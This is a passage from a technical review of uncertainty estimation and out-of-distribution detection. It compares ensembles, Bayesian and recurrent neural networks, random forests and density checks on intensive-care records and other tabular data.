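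Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself work like an ensemble, since each layer adds up the contributions of many units. In his tests on handwritten digits, the networks in a ten-member ensemble disagreed less when they were wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. This fits his explanation but, as he notes, doesn't prove it.

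Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. When the digit networks became wider, their AUROC on pictures of clothing improved slightly. Dern and colleagues provide a formula that helps explain this. They studied a simplified network for predicting numbers, in which the hidden layer has random, fixed weights and training fits only the last layer. If the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is

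$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

Here *D* is the number of hidden units, *N* is the number of training rows, and ‖*h*‖² measures how complicated the fitted function is. Only $r^2(x)$, the variance of a Gaussian process, depends on the new row. Adding hidden units therefore reduces the disagreement by the same factor for every row, which does not change the ranking or the AUROC. A hospital that set its threshold on a smaller ensemble would miss strange rows after switching to a larger one, unless it also lowered the threshold.

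The Gaussian assumption fails for ReLU units. Dern and colleagues found large differences between ensemble variance and Gaussian process variance, so the ranking can change too. They show that, in general, ensemble variance measures how far a member's prediction is expected to be from that of an infinitely wide network, which need not correspond to how little data there is near a row. Their theory covers networks with more hidden units than training rows and little or no weight penalty. In experiments on a table of California house prices, ensembles of ordinary networks were about as accurate as a single network with the same total number of parameters.

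Young makes the stronger claim that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. His first example can be adapted to the newborns. Suppose a complication affects either 10 or 90 percent of newborns, with equal probability, and adult records contain no information about which. The best prediction for a newborn is 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). More adult records cannot reduce it, but observing newborns would. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce.

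He then trained ensembles of eight small networks to minimize their average error across both possibilities. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after long training, because each member had correctly learned to predict 0.5. The true value stayed at 0.368. The standard decomposition would therefore misclassify the uncertainty as aleatoric.

This example concerns networks trained across many possible worlds. A deep ensemble trained once on a single table is closer to Young's second example, a linear model with more features than rows. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the true prior has standard deviation τ, the two variances for a new row *x* are

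$$\text{ensemble: }\ \alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2\qquad\qquad\text{exact posterior: }\ \tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$$

where *Px* is the part of the row that no weighted combination of training rows can reproduce. In Young's simulations, ensembles of 256 models matched the first formula with a median error of 1.9 percent. The size of the disagreement thus depends on α, a training setting. But the two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so both rank new rows in exactly the same order. In this model, an ensemble with a badly chosen α would still be as good an OOD detector as the exact posterior. Young's argument is therefore more damaging to the use of disagreement as a measured quantity than to its use as a ranking.

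### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

If all the members share a mistake, the decomposition can also assign it to the wrong part. This is easiest to see when networks predict a number, such as days in hospital. Each member *m* outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

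where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals, applies the same formulas to repeated dropout passes.

Jiménez and colleagues point out that a network learns its noise variance from its own errors, so the estimate includes any systematic error in the mean. Suppose the true noise variance is 1 but every ensemble member predicts a stay two days too short. The learned variance is then 1 + 2² = 5, and the epistemic term is zero. The patient's stay looks unpredictable, although a better model would have predicted it more accurately. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a deep ensemble on artificial data in which one region had a complicated pattern and almost no noise. The networks missed the pattern and estimated high aleatoric uncertainty there, but their predictions hardly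 differed.

The two estimates can follow each other closely on real data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method to estimate each kind of uncertainty, but the rank correlation between the estimates still reached 0.91 for a model labeled BBB, the usual abbreviation for Bayes by Backprop.

Another paper titled *Position* (2025), this one on language-model agents, describes earlier experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did. The epistemic estimates were just as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where human labelers would disagree.

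That equivalence doesn't hold for networks given rows far outside their training range. In Haas and Hüllermeier's test on such rows, which used song measurements, only the epistemic score was useful. For rows closer to the training data, the ensemble members' predictions are less certain, and the two estimates can rise and fall together.

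## Recurrent networks compared with random forests

A hospital record is a sequence of rows, one for each hour or day, and a recurrent neural network (RNN) reads them in order. After each row, it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier rows. A last layer turns the final hidden state into a logit. The two common kinds of RNN are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new row to add.

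A random forest has no hidden state, so someone has to turn the whole sequence into a single row first.

### Two forms of the same record

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, gave both kinds of model the first 24 hours of intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Each hour had 181 lab results and vital signs, each represented by three numbers: the value, whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. The LSTM read 24 rows of 543 numbers. The forest received the same rows joined end to end as 13,032 columns, plus seven for gender and race.

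Flattening keeps every value, but a forest treats heart rate at hour 5 and heart rate at hour 6 as unrelated columns. A tree has to learn what a fast heart rate means separately for each hour, whereas an RNN applies the same weights at every hour.

Other researchers give the forest less information. *Prediction of chronic kidney disease progression using recurrent neural network* gave the LSTMs a patient's history but gave the forest only the latest time point. Another common choice is to summarize each series for the forest with numbers such as its minimum, average and maximum.

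The choice determines how an error appears in the model's input. Suppose a lab value is 2 all day, but a nurse types 20 at hour 5 and nobody repeats the test until hour 13. Nestor and colleagues filled gaps by carrying the last value forward, so the error would fill eight rows of the LSTM's input and eight columns of the forest's. In a summary, the maximum would become 20 and the average would rise from 2 to 8. A forest given only the last hour would get a normal row.

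Nestor and colleagues also tested GRU-D, a GRU that moves an unmeasured value back toward the average at a learned rate. If the gap halves every hour, a value 100 standard deviations above the average takes about seven hours to come within one standard deviation of it.

A random forest can measure uncertainty by how much its trees' predictions vary. A single RNN gives only one prediction for each input, so a hospital that wants a comparable score needs an ensemble of RNNs or a Bayesian version of the network.

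### What an extreme value does inside an LSTM

The theorems about growing confidence apply to ReLU networks. The effect of an extreme value on an LSTM follows from its equations, which van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017), in *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine*, write as

$$i_t=\sigma(x_tW_i+h_{t-1}U_i+b_i)\qquad f_t=\sigma(x_tW_f+h_{t-1}U_f+b_f)$$

$$o_t=\sigma(x_tW_o+h_{t-1}U_o+b_o)\qquad g_t=\tanh(x_tW_g+h_{t-1}U_g+b_g)$$

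$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the row at hour *t*, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $c_t$ is the cell, which is the network's longer-term memory, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The input gate *i* controls how much of the candidate *g* enters the cell, the forget gate *f* controls how much of the old cell remains, and the output gate *o* controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state.

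The rest of this argument is derived from these equations and is not a published theorem. Suppose one feature in $x_t$ grows without bound while everything else stays fixed. The three gates and the candidate each multiply that feature by a weight and add the result to their other inputs. Unless the weight is zero, the sum goes to plus or minus infinity, so each gate approaches 0 or 1 and the candidate approaches −1 or 1.

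In this example, a unit's input gate and candidate both give a lab value a weight of 1. The table shows how much the unit adds to its cell (*i* times *g*) when the other inputs contribute −1 or +1 to both sums.

| Lab value (standard deviations above average) | Other inputs contribute −1 | Other inputs contribute +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

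For an ordinary lab value, the other inputs determine whether the cell's value rises or falls. At 5 standard deviations, the other inputs have little effect, and increasing the error further changes little. The forget and output gates saturate in the same way. Each cell then keeps its old value, moves by 1, or resets to −1, 0 or 1, depending on the signs of a few weights.

A forest also stops responding once a value passes its last split, but it can still use the other columns. After a tree sends the row down the branch for high lab values, it can split on blood pressure from the same hour, whereas an LSTM with saturated gates can't use that blood pressure at all. If software carries the mistyped value forward for eight hours, the LSTM may lose the patient's other measurements for that whole time.

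The hidden state of each unit always stays between −1 and 1, because *o* is at most 1 and tanh lies between −1 and 1. If the last layer is linear with weights $w_j$ and a constant *b*, the logit *z* satisfies

$$|z-b|\le\sum_j|w_j|$$

With 64 units and output weights of size 0.1, the logit can't exceed 6.4 plus the constant. If the constant is zero, the probability can't exceed 0.998. This is less extreme than the rising ReLU network's probability, which came within 10⁻¹² of certainty, but a doctor is still unlikely to take 99.8 percent as a warning.

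An LSTM needs more than one bad row to reach this limit. A cell that starts at zero can move by at most 1 in one step. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the first row can raise the logit to at most 4.9, a probability of 0.992. After three such rows, the logit can reach 6.37. A GRU can reach the limit after one row, because its update replaces part of the old state directly with a candidate between −1 and 1.

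The limit also requires every unit to move the logit in the same direction. If the signs of the 64 saturated units were random, the logit would typically be within about 0.8 of the constant, which gives probabilities between 0.31 and 0.69. A saturated LSTM can therefore produce probabilities near 0.5 or close to 0 or 1. Training tends to align the units for a column that predicts the outcome, so errors in the most predictive columns are again the most likely to produce confident predictions.

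Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs with 64 units to predict river discharge in 196 Swiss catchments. They calculated that the network could never predict more than 73 millimeters a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 millimeters a day. They also replaced the rainfall on 201 very wet days with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the rain increased, the predicted runoff rose more and more slowly.

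The cells had not fully saturated, especially in the one-day events. Baste and colleagues found that the gates kept new rainfall from entering the cells. More units or more varied training data can help, but they didn't guarantee realistic predictions. If several such networks share a limit near 73, their disagreement can't show that a flood of 183 is possible.

ReLU layers after the LSTM weaken the bound. Suppose the 64 hidden values feed a layer of 64 ReLU units, and all weights have size 0.1. Each ReLU unit can reach 6.4, so the logit can reach 41, and the probability can come within 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. The bound still exists but has no practical effect. If a network also passes a raw number such as age directly to the ReLU layers, bypassing the LSTM, there is no bound, and the result of Hein and colleagues applies to a mistyped age. When Nestor and colleagues searched for settings for their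 LSTM, one option was to replace tanh with ReLU, which would remove the bound inside the LSTM itself.

An error can also fade: if the forget gate is 0.5 at every later hour, about a thousandth of the error's direct contribution to the cell remains after ten hours, compared with about a third if the gate is 0.9. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this by recovery time, the time an LSTM takes to return to its normal state after an anomalous input. Quick recovery protects the prediction, but it also means that a value a nurse mistyped at hour 2 may no longer make an ensemble of LSTMs disagree at hour 24, even though the flattened row still contains it.

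### Two hundred LSTMs and one patient

In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, the largest study of disagreement among medical RNNs, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained 200 LSTMs on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. The networks differed only in their random seed. Each one processed medications, lab results and clinical notes in daily blocks, then combined the LSTM's final output with features such as age and gender in a ReLU layer. An LSTM's state is bounded, but this one had 1,024 units, so the bound placed little practical limit on the logit.

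The 200 networks performed almost identically on the usual measures. Their AUROC for predicting death averaged 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003), and their average calibration error was 1.6 percentage points (standard deviation 0.4).

For some patients, the highest and lowest predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. Two patients with the same average predicted risk could have very different amounts of disagreement between their predictions. Disagreement was lower on average for patients who survived than for those who died.

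Dusenberry and colleagues also checked whether the disagreement would change decisions. They gave each network its own alarm threshold, chosen to catch 70 percent of deaths. Nearly all the networks made the same decision for one example patient, but they were split on another. Whether the second patient triggered an alarm would depend largely on which random seed the hospital used. The networks showed a similar pattern when choosing among possible diagnoses at discharge.

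Training 200 networks takes a lot of computation, so the study also tested Bayesian RNNs, in which some or all of the weights are random. Dusenberry and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights for each prediction. In one version, the only random weights were the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each word, drug or other code. The table compares three of the five versions with the ensemble at predicting death in MIMIC-III and in eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight than AUROC to whether alarms are correct.

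| Model | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III AUPRC | eICU AUROC | eICU AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 LSTMs, averaged | 0.864 | 0.392 | 0.787 | 0.220 |
| Random embeddings only | 0.861 | 0.398 | 0.773 | 0.224 |
| Random output layer only | 0.857 | 0.370 | 0.758 | 0.194 |
| All weights random | 0.855 | 0.383 | 0.782 | 0.228 |

The version with random embeddings roughly matched the ensemble while using 7.2 million parameters, compared with the ensemble's 1.2 billion. The version with only a random output layer did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the hyperparameter search gave the fully random network only 16 LSTM units.

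The paper also reports that every Bayesian version matched or beat the ensemble on cross-entropy loss, but the evidence is weak. On MIMIC-III, the ensemble had the lowest test loss. On eICU, its test loss was 0.2435, far worse than any Bayesian version, while its validation loss of 0.1435 was among the best. No other model had such a large gap between validation and test loss, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

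It is also uncertain whether random embeddings and an ensemble produce widely spread predictions for the same patients. Dusenberry and colleagues compared the spread for four patients and judged it similar by eye, but they did not report a correlation across the whole test set.

The embeddings were somewhat sensitive to rarity. Words with a few hundred occurrences in the clinical notes had wider distributions than common words such as "the". This resembles the advantage of boosted ensembles on categorical data. But each embedding describes one word, so its width can't reveal an unusual combination of common words.

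### Disagreement in different groups of patients

The 200 networks performed best on different groups of patients. Across the ensemble, a network's AUPRC for men correlated at −0.44 with its AUPRC for women, so networks that did better for one sex tended to do worse for the other. Performance on the oldest quarter of adults correlated negatively but more weakly, from −0.18 to −0.37, with performance on other adults and newborns. These differences are not visible in an overall score or when only one network is chosen.

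Disagreement also rose steadily with age, as did mortality, and both were slightly higher in women than in men. The rise in disagreement with age could come from the higher risk alone, because the same variation in logits produces a wider spread of probabilities when the risk is closer to 50 percent. Suppose two patients' logits both vary by 1 in either direction between networks. If one patient's central risk is 2 percent, the predictions range from about 0.7 to 5 percent. If the other's is 30 percent, they range from 14 to 54 percent, a spread nine times as wide.

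The networks disagreed least about newborns, who were in the youngest group. These networks had trained on newborns, so the result is not evidence about the adult model described earlier. The training and test patients came from the same databases and were split at random. The study therefore shows that near-identical networks can disagree about patients like those they trained on, but it doesn't test whether they disagree more about unfamiliar patients.

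Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's earlier work has the same limitation. They applied Monte Carlo dropout to LSTMs with 100 passes per prediction, and accuracy rose slightly on every medical data set, for example from 98.15 to 98.34 percent in heartbeat classification. They also show uncertain predictions for noisy or abnormal signals, but describe these examples as cherry-picked.

One of its tests did use uncertainty to make a decision, in a competition to classify heart sounds as normal, abnormal or too noisy. The ordinary LSTM labelled a recording "noisy" when its predicted probability was between 0.45 and 0.55, and the dropout version did so when the standard deviation across passes exceeded 0.13. The dropout version scored 0.798, compared with 0.778 for the ordinary LSTM. Averaging over passes may account for some of that gain, since it also helped on data sets without a "noisy" option.

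A network tested on newborns in intensive care reached 99.8 percent accuracy, but the test included only three patients and three possible answers. The researchers cut the recordings into short segments and split them at random into training and test sets, so the network may simply have learned to recognize the patients.

### Cheaper ensembles and shifted tables

A newer way to avoid training many full networks is BatchEnsemble, in which the members share most of their weights. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, tested it on tables and extended it to GRUs. Each layer has one weight matrix *W* for all members, and member *k* has three short lists of numbers of its own:

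$$z'=\phi\big((W^\top(z\odot r_k))\odot s_k+b_k\big)$$

The vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ rescale the inputs and outputs of the shared weights, $b_k$ contains a bias for each unit, and φ is the nonlinear activation function. Ten GRUs that shared weights this way needed 10,790 parameters in total, compared with 55,380 for ten separate GRUs.

For the tabular tests, Blørstad and colleagues picked the two most influential numerical columns in each table. They excluded every row in the top or bottom 2.5 percent of either column from training and put these rows in the test set, where they made up about half the total. This shift is much milder than a misplaced decimal point. The table below gives variances for the California house-price task and entropies for the other two tasks, which are classification.

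| Data set and method | Total, familiar | Total, shifted | Epistemic, familiar | Epistemic, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.417 | 0.001 | 0.386 |
| California, BatchEnsemble | 0.013 | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Adult, deep ensemble | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Adult, BatchEnsemble | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Phoneme, deep ensemble | 0.323 | 0.351 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
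| Phoneme, BatchEnsemble | 0.337 | 0.378 | 0.009 | 0.026 |

On California, the deep ensemble's predicted variance gave a clear warning of the shift but was far too large. The ensemble's typical error on the shifted test set was about 0.18, or 0.03 when squared, while its predicted variance was 0.417, over ten times higher. A single network instead underestimated its error, predicting a variance of only 0.044 when its squared error was about 0.29.

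On Adult, which concerns incomes, total uncertainty fell under the shift while epistemic uncertainty rose slightly. An alarm based on predictive entropy would have triggered less often. The fall may be correct, since people with extreme values in an influential column can be easier to classify, but it makes total uncertainty a poor sign that a row is unusual. These figures are averages over whole test sets, and the study didn't calculate an OOD AUROC.

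Blørstad and colleagues tested the recurrent version on two time series, monthly electricity production in the United States and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The GRUs took 12 time steps as input and predicted the next five, using each prediction as input for the next. The shared-weight ensemble had the smallest errors on both series and the lowest loss.

In the Melbourne series, the error went up when Blørstad and colleagues kept only a single GRU's most certain forecasts. With either kind of ensemble, the more certain forecasts were generally more accurate. Neither series included a test with unfamiliar inputs.

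### A direct OOD test with a recurrent network

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested OOD detection in a model with a recurrent part, but on simulated fluids rather than patients. The model replaces part of a computationally demanding flow simulation. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, reduces each snapshot of the flow to a short code. An RNN predicts the next code, and the autoencoder expands it into a new snapshot.

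The training data came from flow behind a cylinder. The three kinds of unfamiliar data were the same flow in a region farther from the training locations, Couette flow (a simple, steady flow between two plates), and random noise in a similar numerical range. The table gives the OOD AUROC for the autoencoder alone and with the RNN added.

| Method | Other region | Couette flow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
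| Six-member ensemble | 0.952 / 0.541 | 1.000 / 0.574 | 1.000 / 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.615 / 0.988 | 0.718 / 0.964 | 0.783 / 0.999 |

The ensemble fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing on the first two kinds of data. The RNNs had all been trained on codes from one autoencoder, but the ensemble paired them with different autoencoders whose codes had other meanings, so its members disagreed even about familiar flows. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each RNN with its own autoencoder would help. The result illustrates the risk of building an ensemble from separately trained parts, but it is weak evidence that recurrence itself harms detection.

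The Gaussian process's perfect scores also call for caution. The model measures distance from the training codes, and the researchers chose its settings partly to maximize the separation between familiar and unfamiliar data, which a hospital can't do for errors it hasn't seen yet.

Two other methods did so poorly on the autoencoder alone that Ebert and colleagues didn't add them to the full model. Monte Carlo dropout scored between 0.55 and 0.65, with a dropout rate of only 0.001. A Laplace approximation limited to 30 parameters scored 0.004 on Couette flow, so it nearly always assigned lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar flow than to the familiar one.

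### Forests and RNNs on the same hospital records

Nestor and colleagues compared random forests and RNNs under a real shift, although they measured accuracy and not uncertainty. Public versions of MIMIC-III hide the true dates of care, but the researchers obtained the years, so they could train each model on past patients and test it on later ones. In 2008 the hospital changed its record software, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045.

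The raw version of the data had a separate column for each code, so the change emptied the old columns and filled new ones. The grouped version used clinicians' knowledge to merge codes for the same measurement. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care, averaged over the test years, and its largest fall from the first test year to any later one.

| Model | Raw, average | Raw, largest fall | Grouped, average | Grouped, largest fall |
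|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The random forest had the best average performance on both raw data and grouped codes, but it also had the largest drop on raw data. The LSTM had the largest drop on grouped codes, so how researchers prepared the columns mattered more than whether the model was recurrent. Only GRU-D began to recover on raw data, after about two years of records from the new system.

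This does not show which model would have given a better warning. After the software change, the old columns contained gaps rather than extreme values, so a patient looked untested. The trees in a forest might agree with each other about such a patient, as might the LSTMs in an ensemble. A simple check for empty columns would have caught the change on the first day.

Later work on transfer between hospitals also favors trees for accuracy. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) trained models on one intensive-care database and tested them on another. Boosted trees given summary features performed best on all four tasks for MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, but a GRU did best on some tasks for other databases.

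### Prediction intervals from a forest and an LSTM

*Surrogate Ensemble Forecasting for Dynamic Climate Impact Models* (Kuehnert, McGlynn and colleagues, 2022) compares the uncertainty of a forest with that of an LSTM. Both models learned to imitate a simulation that uses temperature and rainfall to calculate how readily malaria spreads in Nairobi. The forest was a quantile regression forest with 1,000 trees. The LSTM was Bayesian in that it used Monte Carlo dropout, with a rate of 0.5 and 200 passes.

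Each model produced an interval from the 16th to the 84th percentile of its predictions, which should contain about 68 percent of the true values. In the first test, on 15 weather forecasts for the same six months as the training data, the forest's intervals contained 82.9 percent and the LSTM's 61.8 percent. In the second test, on a later year, they contained 80.6 and 61.1 percent.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forest did better because its intervals were narrower and still contained more of the true values. However, the LSTM was better calibrated. Its coverage missed the target by about 7 percentage points in each test, compared with 12 to 15 for the forest. The forest's intervals contained more true values than the target required, so they could have been even narrower.

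The forest's interval includes variation between similar days, whereas the LSTM's dropout interval reflects only changes in the network's own prediction. The dropout interval should therefore miss some outcomes unless the task has almost no noise.

The models also received different inputs, which may explain part of the forest's advantage. The forest received the weather on the day it was predicting, while the LSTM predicted each day from the 49 days before it. The experiment shows that a forest can give useful intervals for a time series without reading it as a sequence, but neither test was designed to include unfamiliar inputs.

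### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that compares OOD detection by a random forest and an RNN on the same records. The tests by Haas and Hüllermeier and by Malinin and colleagues included no recurrent networks.

*BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) has the closest design for patient records. It combines MIMIC-III with a database from a children's hospital in China and divides the patients into three groups: adults, newborns and the Chinese children. A model trains on one group and predicts for all three, using data from the first 24 hours of a stay. Other tests separate patients by sex or age band. The benchmark measures accuracy, calibration and confidence. Avati and colleagues found that all the algorithms they tested generalized poorly under these shifts.

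They also sensibly judge confidence by whether it falls on an unfamiliar group when accuracy falls there. If a model still predicts well for that group, lower confidence is less justified.

A direct comparison could test an ensemble of LSTMs and a random forest on these groups and report the total and epistemic scores separately. It should also include errors in single values, because the derivation above implies the models would respond differently to them. The table gives the expected effects if the software doesn't carry values forward.

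| Change to the record | Forest, flattened hours | Forest, minimum, average and maximum | LSTM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same typing error at hour 2 or hour 23 | Depends on the splits for each hour | Identical scores | The early error may have faded |
| An error 100 or 10,000 times too large | Same score beyond the last split | Same score beyond the last split | Nearly the same score once the gates saturate |
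| Ordinary values in a scrambled order | Score may change | Score can't change | Score may change |

The scrambled record is the clearest test of what a model gains by reading events in order. Its values are all normal and its summaries are identical to the original record's, so a forest that receives only summaries can't detect the change. An LSTM ensemble could detect it, but only if its members learned different things about the order of events.

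## Comparisons on intensive-care records

Several studies have tested ordinary networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks on intensive-care patients unlike those in their training data. Ulmer and colleagues ran a broad comparison in 2020, and later work has repeated parts of it. These studies also include density and distance checks for comparison. If an uncertainty score misses a group of patients that a simple density check detects, the score is at fault. If both miss it, the group may be hard to distinguish from other patients.

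### Checks for unusual rows

An autoencoder compresses a row *x* into a short code and then rebuilds the row from the code. If *f* is the compressing network and *g* the rebuilding one, the score is the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The autoencoder that Ulmer and colleagues used compresses each row's 588 columns into 15 numbers. It can only do this by exploiting regularities in the training data, such as the link between systolic and average blood pressure. It reconstructs a row badly if the row breaks those regularities or contains a value far outside the usual range.

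Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) does something similar with linear formulas. It models each row as a combination of a few hidden factors *z*, plus equal random noise ε in every column:

$$x=Wz+\mu+\varepsilon$$

If the factors and the noise are normally distributed, so are the rows, with mean μ and covariance $WW^\top+\sigma^2I$. The score is the negative logarithm of a row's density under this distribution. Far from the data, the score grows with the square of the distance, so it can't level off the way a network ensemble's uncertainty does.

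The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row lies from the average of the nearest class, after allowing for the spread and correlation of the columns:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two blood-pressure columns each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both gets a score of 4.2. A patient who is two above on one and two below on the other gets a score of 80, even though each value is equally common on its own.

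Nearest-neighbor distance, the distance to the *k*-th closest training row, requires no assumptions about the shape of the data. The local outlier factor refines it by comparing the density around a row with the density around its neighbors.

Autoencoders and PPCA usually work on the columns of the table. Researchers often compute the other two distances in a classifier's last hidden layer instead, so those distances depend on the features the classifier has learned but not on its confidence. None of the four methods measures uncertainty about the label, so an adult with an ordinary record and an even chance of survival gets a low score from all of them.

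### The models and the records

Ulmer and colleagues trained their models on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. They used the 14 variables that both databases contain, such as heart rate and blood glucose. For each variable, they calculated six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) over seven stretches of the first 48 hours, which gives the 588 columns.

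The comparison covered logistic regression, a plain neural network, a network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop, and three kinds of network ensemble: ordinary, bootstrapped and anchored. It included no random forest or boosted trees. Most models predicted death about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but Bayes by Backprop reached only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU. For models that give several predictions per patient, the uncertainty scores were the standard deviation, the predictive entropy and the mutual information.

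Two of the same researchers had worked on an earlier comparison, *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020), which used the same MIMIC-III stays with 714 columns. It compared an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrapped logistic regression with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a distribution. It scored the classifiers' uncertainty by the entropy of their predictions, so it did not measure epistemic uncertainty separately.

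Azizmalayeri and colleagues later tested 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. Seven were density models, and the other 17 were scores computed from a single trained classifier, which was a plain network, a ResNet (a network with connections that skip layers) or an FT-Transformer. Transformers use attention, which combines the columns with weights that depend on the row. The researchers left out ensembles and random forests, so they retested the 2020 findings about plain networks and density models but not those about disagreement.

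### Corrupted values

To simulate typing errors, Ulmer and colleagues scaled one column at a time across the whole test set, by factors of up to 10,000. They repeated this 100 times with different columns and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the corrupted rows from the originals. A useful score should separate them better as the error grows, but for most of the network methods the AUROC fell to well below 0.5, regardless of the score, as one would expect from the theorems about ReLU networks. PPCA and the autoencoder did well on the test.

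The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop also avoided the collapse. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors keep the ensemble's members diverse but make its mortality predictions slightly worse. They attribute the success of Bayes by Backprop to underfitting. Its AUROC for mortality was 0.63, so a hospital would not deploy it and would have little use for its warnings.

Meijerink and colleagues had found the same pattern with 30 randomly chosen columns. When they rescaled a column, the average uncertainty of their ensembles fell, while the autoencoder's error rose. They also saw this on a table of bank customers, where bootstrapped logistic regression did especially badly. Logistic regression has only one slope per column, so an extreme value will usually move the predictions of its bootstrapped copies in the same direction.

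The later benchmark confirms the failure of softmax confidence and puts numbers on it. The table gives the OOD AUROC on eICU.

| Detector | Column × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| PPCA | 0.807 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Plain network, softmax confidence | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Plain network, after temperature scaling | 0.404 | 0.270 | 0.140 |
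| Plain network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| ResNet, softmax confidence | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| ResNet, Mahalanobis distance | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| FT-Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| FT-Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |

Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance gave opposite results on the same plain network and rows. The large hidden values that make a ReLU network nearly certain are also far from the hidden values of every training patient. The hidden values therefore contain evidence that the row is unusual, but softmax confidence doesn't reflect it.

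Ulmer and colleagues, and later Zadorozhny and colleagues, reported that scores computed from a trained classifier do poorly on medical tables. In the benchmark, this was true of scores based on confidence but not of those based on distance.

The transformer's confidence never fell far below chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to attention, which accounts for relationships between columns. Another possible reason is layer normalization, a standard part of such transformers that rescales their internal values and so keeps the logits from growing without limit. In a small example with two features, the transformer still became more confident in some directions away from the data.

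Even the best detectors reached only about 0.9. One likely cause is that some of the "corrupted" rows may have been identical to the originals, because multiplying zero by 1,000 leaves zero. The test also changes a single summary column, whereas a nurse who types 20 instead of 2 changes the maximum, mean, standard deviation and skew of that measurement over several periods. The results for a factor of 10, the size of a misplaced decimal point, may therefore understate how well density checks catch real typing errors.

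### Records from another database

When Ulmer and colleagues treated one database as unfamiliar data for models trained on the other, the density models again did best in both directions. Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble detected eICU patients as unfamiliar after training on MIMIC-III, and the bootstrapped ensemble and dropout improved slightly. None of these four methods detected MIMIC-III patients as unfamiliar after training on eICU. Ulmer and colleagues concluded that the successes came from quirks of the training data and the particular weights, and were not reliable.

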